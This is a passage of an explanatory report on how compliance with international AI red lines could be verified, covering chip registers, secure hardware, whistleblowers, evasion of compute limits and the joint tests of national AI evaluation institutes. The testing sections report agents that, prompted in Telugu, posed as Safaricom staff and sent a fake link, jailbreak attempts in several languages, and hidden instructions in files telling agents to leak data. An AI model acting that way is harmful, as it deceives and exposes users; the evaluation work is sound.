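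The most detailed records would come from the chips. A chip could sign a certificate confirming which code and data produced a model. Limited versions exist, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, since researchers working alone on small budgets have broken leading manufacturers' security features. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Another option is to put a simple, secure processor next to each chip, in a box that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

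### Is the deployed model the one that passed?

Once a verifier has the fingerprint of the weights it tested, it needs evidence that thousands of servers are running the same weights. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, describes one way to get this evidence. Many AI chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can run approved code without exposing the data to either side. The chip can confirm which weights and code it loaded, and the verifier can compare them with those it tested.

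This does not require the developer to reveal the weights. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine, while revealing only the result. According to Baker and colleagues, AISI has piloted such technology with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety evaluations confidentially. Checking every server that runs a commercial model is a much bigger job.

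The other way is for the verifier to run a random sample of recorded requests through the tested model in the trusted cluster and compare the answers with the recorded ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using network records to check that a data centre runs only approved models. If the operator sent 5% of requests to another model, 59 reliable comparisons would again give the verifier a 95% chance of detecting this. The comparison is difficult in practice because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. If the verifier tolerates those differences, the operator may be able to hide small changes to the model.

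For some red lines, the verifier has to compare the model's tools and filters, as well as its weights, with those used in the test. Every update changes the fingerprint, so an agreement would have to specify which changes need a new test.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims its tools could support, including that the model on a given set of chips is one that has passed particular evaluations. Amodo, which develops these tools, is asking companies and governments which claims matter most, so it doesn't yet know exactly what the tools should prove.

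### People who know about a secret project

A secret data centre needs builders, engineers and researchers, and any of them could report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests anonymous channels, large rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The proposed rewards are based on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

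The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on its size. If each person had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, a project with 500 people would have a 92% chance of exposure, and one with 20 people about 10%. A government would also pick people it trusts and watch them closely, so the real chances may be lower.

Inspectors could interview staff or work permanently inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that auditors could easily spot forbidden training because most AI companies already log their experiments and record their employees' screens and keystrokes. That is plausible for a company the auditors know about and can enter, but such records would not help them find a separate project elsewhere.

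Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared AI projects without permission, by intercepting messages, following payments or recruiting informants. Their evidence is hard for an international body to use because an agency may refuse to reveal its source, and other countries then have no way to check the claim.

### Which methods are ready

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, divides verification into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and monitoring hardware in data centres under infrastructure. The researchers, from China, the United States and elsewhere, say only that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

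Baker and colleagues instead describe six layers, each of which could in principle check all four claims without the others:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that record data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Separate layers help because a cheat has to get past all of them. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they fail independently, the cheat has a 12.5% chance of escaping all three. But a small team in a hidden building could escape the sensors, the interviewers and the whistleblower programme for the same reason, so the real chance of escape may be much higher.

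The development times in the table below are Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates and exclude the time governments would need to agree.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Under a year | Chips already sold to unknown owners |
| Counting chips on site | Under a year | Covers only sites that inspectors can enter |
| Satellite images | Under a year | Small or disguised sites |
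| Limits on data exchange between chips | Under a year | Training that needs little communication |
| Comparing power use with known jobs | Under two years | Inspectors need temporary access to code |
| Recomputing samples of training | One to five years | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Location signals from chips | Two to four years | Someone could extract a chip's secret key |
| Secure processor next to each chip | Two to five years | Needs new hardware in large numbers |
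| Fingerprints of network traffic | Design published in 2026 | Disks that people carry out |
| Records signed by the chip | Limited versions exist | Security flaws in current chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready to set up | Small, loyal teams |

Most of the methods that governments could introduce soonest involve counting chips or looking for buildings. Methods that would show what the chips are doing without exposing the developer's code mostly need several more years.

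### Ways around the checks

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem for compute limits. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell a hundredfold, 1,000 chips could do in 29 days what now takes 100,000 chips. The research behind such improvements is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so frontier researchers still need big computers to find out which are useful.

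Baker and colleagues accept that controlling compute cannot keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and prepare defences before others can build similar ones. This aim is more modest than a permanent red line, and probably more realistic.

Developers can also add abilities after the main training run. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for this later training. A hundred chips, which would fit in a shipping container, could reach that limit in 29 days. Developers can also give a model better tools, which requires no training. For these changes, repeated tests of the model are more useful than counting chips, but they only help if the verifier knows the model exists.

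A developer could evade any rule that exempts small data centres by dividing a training run between sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have the same total computing power as one site with 100,000, and each would draw only about 5 MW. The connections between sites would slow the training, but methods for training across distant sites are improving. Satellite images probably would not help inspectors detect such a run, but a complete register of chips would, because they could add up what each owner has.

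When a developer releases a model with open weights, inspectors can easily check that the published file is the one they tested. But no register would include the copies that people then run on a few chips of their own, so inspectors would have to test the model before its release.

The hardest case is a secret project run by a government, which can build its own power supply, disguise the site, choose loyal staff and order officials to lie to inspectors. The government may also have bought the chips before the agreement began. Counting every new chip would limit how far such a project could grow, but would not reveal the chips it already had. Chip records, satellites and intelligence together give a reasonable chance of discovering the largest projects, but no method now available can give much assurance of finding one with a few thousand chips.

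### What the institutes do not do

The national institutes test models that developers give them, and AISI's pilot is a small step towards proving which model a tester examined. The institutes do not currently keep a register of chips, inspect data centres, monitor data-centre networks or recompute training runs. They also do not search for undeclared sites, which is mainly a job for intelligence agencies.

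The institutes could help develop some of these methods without new legal powers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the institutes fund research and join pilot projects with companies. For example, an institute could recompute 59 segments of a training run that a developer had volunteered, and report how often honestly reported segments failed to match.

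## What the network of institutes is and what its members can do

A pilot like that would need staff, money and a willing developer. Britain's AISI has all three, but it is only one of the Network's ten members, and the resources of most of the others are poorly documented. The Network lets the institutes compare methods, but it has never been responsible for inspecting developers.

### From Seoul to San Diego

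Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at an AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed that their institutes would work closely together, and the United States opened a dialogue with the EU's AI Office about developing tests jointly.

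The plan for a wider network came out of the Seoul summit, where the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* on 21 May 2024. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and said their institutes might exchange tests, share information about models' abilities and risks, and monitor harms and safety incidents. All of this was optional, and CSIS pointed out that the leaders had not defined any specific goals or ways of working.

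Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members. In September 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed that Kenya would fill the last place instead.

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They had not yet settled how to govern the Network or how often to meet, according to a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*). The meeting covered the risks of AI-generated content, model testing, and risk assessment.

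Both leading institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Network did the same in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They adopted the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became Network Coordinator.

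The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the coordinator's role only as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI, and does not mention any authority over the other members. Since then the Network has published two sets of advice on evaluation, the second around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

### What the Network lacks

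The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety" and the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". It sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. In each area the members say what they "plan" to do, and they qualify each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Monitoring incidents, which was on the list in Seoul, is not one of the four areas.

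The Network has no treaty behind it, and a member can withhold a test result from the others without breaking a promise. The mission statement doesn't give the Network the right to enter a company's premises or demand a model, nor does it make anyone responsible for judging whether a country or developer is keeping a rule. If two institutes tested the same model and disagreed about whether it had crossed a red line, the founding documents would offer no way to settle the disagreement.

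Nor do those documents give the Network any staff or budget of its own. At the San Francisco meeting it announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, which might look like a common fund. In fact the money came from separate donors:

| Donor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million for one year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
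| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by developers and philanthropists | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These pledges add up to about $11.3 million, counting only one year of the Korean and Australian money. A verification body could not rely on pledges like these, because a government that disliked a finding could stop paying for the inspections.

The loose arrangement let the members hold their first meeting six months after the Seoul summit, almost certainly sooner than if they had needed to negotiate and ratify a treaty. It also let governments with very different laws join without changing those laws.

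### Ten members, very unequal

The Network does not seem to have grown. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published around the July meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten members as in 2024. India, which has set up a similar institute, is not on the list. Neither are China and Germany, although Britain named Germany in April 2026 as one of the "middle powers" it wants to work with on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

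In the table, dashes mark missing figures.

| Member | Body and host | Power to demand a model | Yearly budget and staff | Agreements, tests and other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI (formerly CAISI), in NIST | None | About $15 million; under a third of AISI's staff | Agreements with five developers; over 40 evaluations by May 2026, few of them published |
| United Kingdom | AISI, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | £66 million; over 100 technical staff | Agreements with the major developers; over 30 models tested, many results published |
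| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act | – | Code of practice for developers |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | None known | – | Paper on evaluating with limited resources |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | None known | – | Paper on what evaluators should disclose |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | None known | – | Helped lead the Network's first joint test |
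| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | None known | Only the 2024 research pledge is known | Research on AI-generated content |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | None known | Only the 2024 research pledge is known | Agreement with AISI, including staff exchanges |
| Japan | Japanese AI Safety Institute | None known | – | One of the earliest institutes |
| Kenya | – | None known | – | Had no institute when it joined |

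Only the EU's member belongs to an authority that can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. AISI has the best-documented testing team but lacks these powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that granting them would require legislation. In the autumn of 2026, an American request kept new models from AISI for 17 days, which the paper describes as proof that AISI can no longer take its access for granted.

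In principle, the Commission could appoint people from another institute as its independent experts, which would combine its legal powers with that institute's skills. It is unclear whether the Commission would choose the staff of a foreign government, or whether a developer would accept them as independent.

The gap between the members was obvious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. The other eight members had to rely on what AISI published six days later and could not repeat the test to check for mistakes.

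Smaller institutes can still do useful work on models with open weights, because they can download them without anyone's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute with no developer agreements can therefore test for abilities that the leading companies' models had about half a year ago. It would need computers powerful enough to run the model and people who can build good tests or adapt somebody else's.

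Staff exchanges could spread those skills. Australia joined the Network before it had an institute. It has since created one, which will monitor and test new AI capabilities, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Under an agreement signed in May 2026, the Australian institute will share research findings and information on frontier models with AISI, and the two can lend each other staff (DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). Much of the practical cooperation between members happens under two-way agreements like this one, outside the Network. AISI can share what it has learned with the Australians, but it may not be able to share a developer's model with them.

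### Fifteen million dollars against sixty-six million pounds

In a November 2026 commentary carried by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, policy researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin wrote that the American centre has a yearly budget of only $15 million, while AISI has almost $90 million. They contrasted these budgets with the number of notable models released in 2025, when American developers released 59 and British developers released one.

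The British figure is reliable because it comes from AISI itself, which gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. That is about $88 million at the exchange rate used by the New York Times, which converts the government's total commitment to the institute, £360 million, into about $480 million.

The American figure is harder to confirm, because NIST's page about the centre does not give a budget. The best breakdown is in Transformer's article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that Congress provided $10 million for the year and that a government technology fund lent the centre another $10 million, spread over two years. That makes $15 million for the year, a third of it borrowed. The New York Times reported that the centre had about $10 million for 2026, which matches the amount from Congress alone.

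AISI has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and, according to Transformer, more than three times the staff. DSIT, the British ministry that runs AISI, reports that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. If AISI has 100 to 150 employees in total, the American centre has at most 30 to 50.

These comparisons leave out resources that both institutes get from elsewhere. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The American centre can call on specialists from the Departments of Defense and Energy, the National Security Agency and other agencies through a joint task force. Its agreements with developers also allow tests in classified facilities. For a red line on nuclear or biological weapons, this access could help more than a bigger budget, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

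The institutes' output is also hard to compare. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 models. One model can go through several evaluations, so the American centre has not necessarily examined more models.

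Transformer argues that AISI gets better results than the American centre. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found, and none that the centre found. This is suggestive, but companies decide what to put in those documents, and the centre may have reported some findings only in secret. The centre had found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent a year earlier.

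The two also differ in what they publish. AISI has released detailed results for American models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra. The recent assessments that NIST lists are of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, although the centre has since released one of GLM-5.2. A government that publishes weaknesses in its rivals' models but not in those of its own companies will struggle to persuade those rivals that its tests are fair.

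### Expertise without authority

The American centre's main problem is that no company or government department has to act on its findings, and money would not solve that. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic had to take it offline, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders.

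The centre's leadership is also exposed to politics. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

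One of the two officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later made the request that cut AISI off from new models. The Network had no rule against an official who helped run one member making such a request about another, and the members' promise to cooperate "as appropriate" did not rule it out.

Congress has considered strengthening the centre. As of July 2026, one bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and put the centre in charge of licensing private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow its recommendations. These measures would bring the United States closer to a working verification system than any agreement within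 the Network, but the full draft has almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

AISI has more influence at home. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. It is a directorate of a ministry rather than an independent agency, which gives it intelligence expertise and quick access to ministers. An international inspectorate would need some distance from both intelligence agencies and ministers.

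Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to rely less on testing models before release. They suggest that it work with ARIA, the British agency that funds high-risk research, to develop a research programme on verification or on identifying and tracing AI agents. They think AISI could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. Its independence from Washington is limited, but research on verification tools would depend less on early access to models than its current work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching its technical staff.

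### What the American centre wants from the Network

By October 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the documents that describe its work now refer to "SI systems". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are also on the Beijing list.

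Its other tasks are about competition. The centre evaluates the systems of America's adversaries and looks for hidden backdoors in them. Abroad, it is supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The U.S. Department of Commerce set both international aims in nearly the same words in June 2025, before the name changed.

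The centre describes its role in the Network in similar terms. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it takes part to encourage technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will argue there for US interests and for approaches to evaluation that reflect "gold-standard measurement science".

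National interest was part of the American case for the Network from the start. In 2024, under the previous administration, CSIS recommended the Network partly as a way to advocate for US interests abroad, since European rules on frontier models would mostly affect American companies. The government now states this motive more openly and has added countering authoritarian influence as a goal.

The aims still allow technical cooperation. A government that wants gold-standard measurement has good reason to agree with others on how many attempts and how large a token budget a model should get. But it is likely to resist if those methods become the basis for binding limits on American companies. China would have to accept tests designed in a forum that one of its leading members uses to counter "authoritarian influence".

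### Two readings of the new name

Some observers see the Network's new name as a retreat from safety. The news service MLex headlined its article *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The American institute had dropped the word from its name six months earlier. NIST did not use the word when it described the Network's work in February 2026, and in May it removed "safety" from the name of a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* places the consortium's renaming in a wider American shift away from safety.

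There is also some evidence that the network's focus has changed. In 2024 the members wrote of minimising harm, and one of their three priorities was assessing the risks of advanced systems. The San Diego announcement is about measurement and evaluation, and it presents public trust as a way to increase AI adoption and create jobs.

The official explanation is that the Network's priorities have evolved and that the science of measurement has to keep up with the technology. Supporters can point out that the argument about adoption is old. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the American institute before "safety" was removed from its name, told CSIS in 2024 that safety promotes trust and trust promotes adoption. When the institute was renamed, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of an American advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for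 AI Standards and Innovation*.

*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) makes a stronger case for the renamed Network's work. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares making AI policy without agreed measurements to regulating road safety without crash tests or speed limits. She would link the institutes to the UN's scientific panel on AI so that more countries have a say in what the institutes measure and how.

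Verification needs this kind of work because test settings, such as the token budget, can change the result. A narrow technical mandate may also have helped keep the United States in the Network. The US administration removed "safety" from its institute's name, but it hosted the San Diego meeting and credits the institute with founding the Network.

A retreat from safety probably explains why the word "safety" disappeared, at least on the American side, but it describes what the institutes do less well. AISI has tested for dangerous hacking skills more thoroughly since the change, and the American centre still has biological and chemical weapons on its list. The Network also had no power to check compliance under its old name, so a verifier lost little when the name changed. The loss of risk assessment as a shared priority matters more, because measurement can establish that a model took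 over a hardened network, but someone still has to decide whether that crosses a red line.

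## What the institutes' joint tests and shared methods have shown

If two institutes test the same model for the same ability, a verifier needs their results to match or to know why they differ. Members of the Network have run such tests in three joint exercises and have since written shared advice on testing.

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
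| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 on fraud and leaks, 119 on hacking |
| Languages | 14 for one benchmark | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the main tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and leaks); United Kingdom, EU, Australia (hacking) |
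| Runs | – | One per language and model | One per language and model; ten per hacking task |

Nine members took part in both later exercises: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either later exercise. The hacking tests did, however, use software from the American centre.

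### One model, three scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot, in which the three institutes tested Meta's open model Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in Singapore's.

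The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the token limit, which can cut the model off before it finishes, and to the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text. After they corrected for these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means that about 60% of the errors in its first result had come from the test rather than the model. The British score was 94.8%, give or take 0.6 points, still slightly lower than the American one.

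On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes got different scores, though none had made a mistake. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and scored it at 73.3. Singapore's added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute had the model reason first, spent longer improving its instructions, and got 82.7. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, although each had a margin of error below half a point. Those margins cover only chance variation, not the testers' choices.

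If a treaty had set a limit of 80 on this test, the American institute would have reported a breach and the other two would not have. Requiring everyone to use the same prompt would end the disagreement but might make the result less accurate. If all three had used the British prompt, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 73, but they would have missed what the model could do with better instructions.

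The teams began debugging because their scores differed, so they might have missed a fault that all three shared. Testers may also stop looking for errors once their results agree. The participants suggested pre-registration, in which testers write down their methods before they see any results.

### What translation changes

The second exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

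The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), gives average rates of acceptable answers of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Results were mostly a little worse in other languages than in English, but on privacy one model did 14 points worse in English than in its best other language. Attempts to trick the models worked best in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. A verifier checking that a system "always refuses" would have to test it in many languages, because testing any single language could miss the worst results.

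Translating a prompt can also change what it tests. The Canadian institute translated prompts about intellectual property into Cantonese and judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping the user no longer counted as a violation.

Agents make translation harder, because their tools also contain text. The third exercise gave agents simulated tools, such as one for sending money, and tested them on fraud and on leaks of private information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents converted Telugu names back into English. The tool then couldn't find a match, and the task failed.

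In a test of ability, a failure like this looks like compliance. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but completed only part of it, and concluded that they were less capable in Farsi rather than more careful. The team expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. When asked in Telugu, both agents posed as customer service staff of the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and sent a customer a fake link. They refused the same request in English, so an English-only test would have missed the problem.

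### Settings and broken tasks

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 40 professional-level tasks from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 from another called Intercode. They ran each task ten times with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, then varied the settings one at a time. Institutes from Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results.

Most of the changes made little difference. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect on success. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models ran Python from the command line instead. Doubling the token budget improved success very little. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. With the same settings, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench.

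These results seem to contradict the pilot, but they come from two fairly weak models and have wide margins of error. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might make better use of extra tokens, as Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because its other settings restricted it to more likely tokens. A verifier that accepted a developer's choice of temperature could therefore badly underestimate a model's capabilities. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models and attributes the decline to Model F.

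Some of the tasks were broken. One gave the agent the wrong name for a file it had to open ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A better model might have worked around these problems, but Seah and colleagues suggest that testers consider leaving out tasks that keep failing because of them.

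Test results also depend on how testers combine repeated runs. On about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A model that solves a task three times in ten has a 30% success rate, but it has also shown that it can do the task. An agreement that bans an ability would have to specify whether the success rate or any single success counts.

### Who decides that a model failed

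Hacking tasks usually have a checkable answer, but tests of fraud and privacy are harder to score. In the second and third exercises, people labelled the results, and the institutes compared these labels with those of a "judge", another language model that scores answers automatically.

In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with the human annotators in up to 18.9% of cases, depending on the language. They disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human annotators thought it encouraged the user.

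Disagreement was greater with agents, at 15% to 36% for the better of two judges and 23% to 41% for the other. The judges were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. According to the Japanese institute's figures, people passed one agent on 49% of openly malicious English tasks, while the judge passed it on 66%. But when an attacker had hidden an instruction in a file or web page telling the agent to leak information, people passed the same agent 84% of the time and the judge only 28%.

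Errors this large would make it hard to check compliance with a strict red line. If a model crossed the line in three of 300 runs, a scorer that is wrong 15% of the time would mislabel about 45 runs. People would have to check far more than the flagged runs, since the scorer might also have missed the three real breaches.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. On a set of 25 harmless but risky English tasks, Japan's appendix reports that the weaker agent passed 28% (seven tasks), while Australia's reports that what appears to be the same agent passed 12% (three tasks). The report does not explain the difference, but some annotators marked technical failures as "not applicable" while others insisted on a pass or a fail.

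The stronger agent passed 46% of tasks on average across the nine languages, and the weaker one 23%. These pass rates are misleading because an agent could fail not only by behaving dangerously but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. The French institute recommended looking at each kind of task separately, and the Korean institute wanted a separate refusal rate. To check compliance with a red line, a verifier would need to count only the cases in which an agent did what the red line forbids.

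Singapore and South Korea followed this up in June 2026 with a smaller exercise on agents that leak data during ordinary use, without being attacked. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) attribute some of the inconsistency between human and automated scoring to differing opinions about a task and its context. Better software will not remove these differences, so the parties would have to settle doubtful cases beforehand, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor.

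### What the members agreed

In February 2026, following the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should

- decide what they are testing for before they build or run the test;
- report their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work;
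- choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and make the test realistic;
- consider other languages and cultures.

This is sensible advice, and much of it addresses problems the exercises exposed. But it leaves the important choices to each evaluator, so two institutes could follow all eight points and still report 73 and 83 for the same model, as long as both explained their prompts.

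The members left five questions open. One was whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. A risk model is essential for a red line, because without one a high score has no clear connection to the danger. The members also had not agreed on what to prioritise when resources are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model.

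Three institutes have since published their own answers, which the AI Security Institute summarises. France advises starting from the decision that the test will inform, and first running tests that need few resources to see whether more thorough ones are worthwhile. In its paper on testing whole systems, Singapore recommends judging both the outcome and how the system reached it. Canada argues for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as test data on weapons or hacking. A developer accused of crossing a red line would want to see that material, so a verifier would need a way to show it to the developer's experts in confidence.

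### The guidance of July 2026

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first full guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives non-binding advice to outside evaluators. It recommends running several trials of each task, keeping complete logs, recording the exact model version and settings, and checking automated judges against human labels.

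They should also divide their tasks into three groups, with two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves, 70% to 80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Otherwise they might tune the prompts to particular tasks and overstate the model's general ability.

This division leaves few tasks for the final score of a red-line test. A benchmark with 40 tasks, like Cybench, would leave 8 to 12. If repeats of a task always give the same result, a model that fails all 12 could still have a success rate of up to 22% on tasks of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 8 tasks, the figure is 31%. The members stress that the percentages for dividing the tasks are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks matters more. A verifier would probably also want to count successes during tuning, because a model that breaks into a network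 while testers are adjusting the prompt has still shown that it can.

A hosting company can run a model in a degraded form, for example by storing its weights less precisely. To detect this, the guidance recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores or with other evaluations. This check works only if the developer is honest, because a developer that wanted its model to look weak could publish low scores and supply a degraded version to match.

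Most of what a red-line test needs is outside the document's scope:

| Left out | What a verifier would need it for |
|---|---|
| Tests of agents | Hacking and self-copying |
| Attacks on safeguards | Checking whether refusals hold up |
| Tests of what a model tends to do | Limits on behaviour |
| Studies of how much AI helps people | "Substantial help" with weapons |
| Assessment by subject experts | Specialist work that software cannot grade |
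| Building new tests | Replacing tests that developers have seen |
| Interpreting results | Deciding whether a score is a breach |

Many of the recommended practices also apply to agents, and the document lists other guides for agents. The members have chosen agents as a main subject for their next round of advice.

### How close this comes to an inspection

The exercises were useful practice for the technical part of verification, but they left out nearly everything that would make an inspection difficult. Anyone could already download the models named in the reports and the two used in the hacking tests, so the institutes did not have to negotiate for access or protect a secret model.

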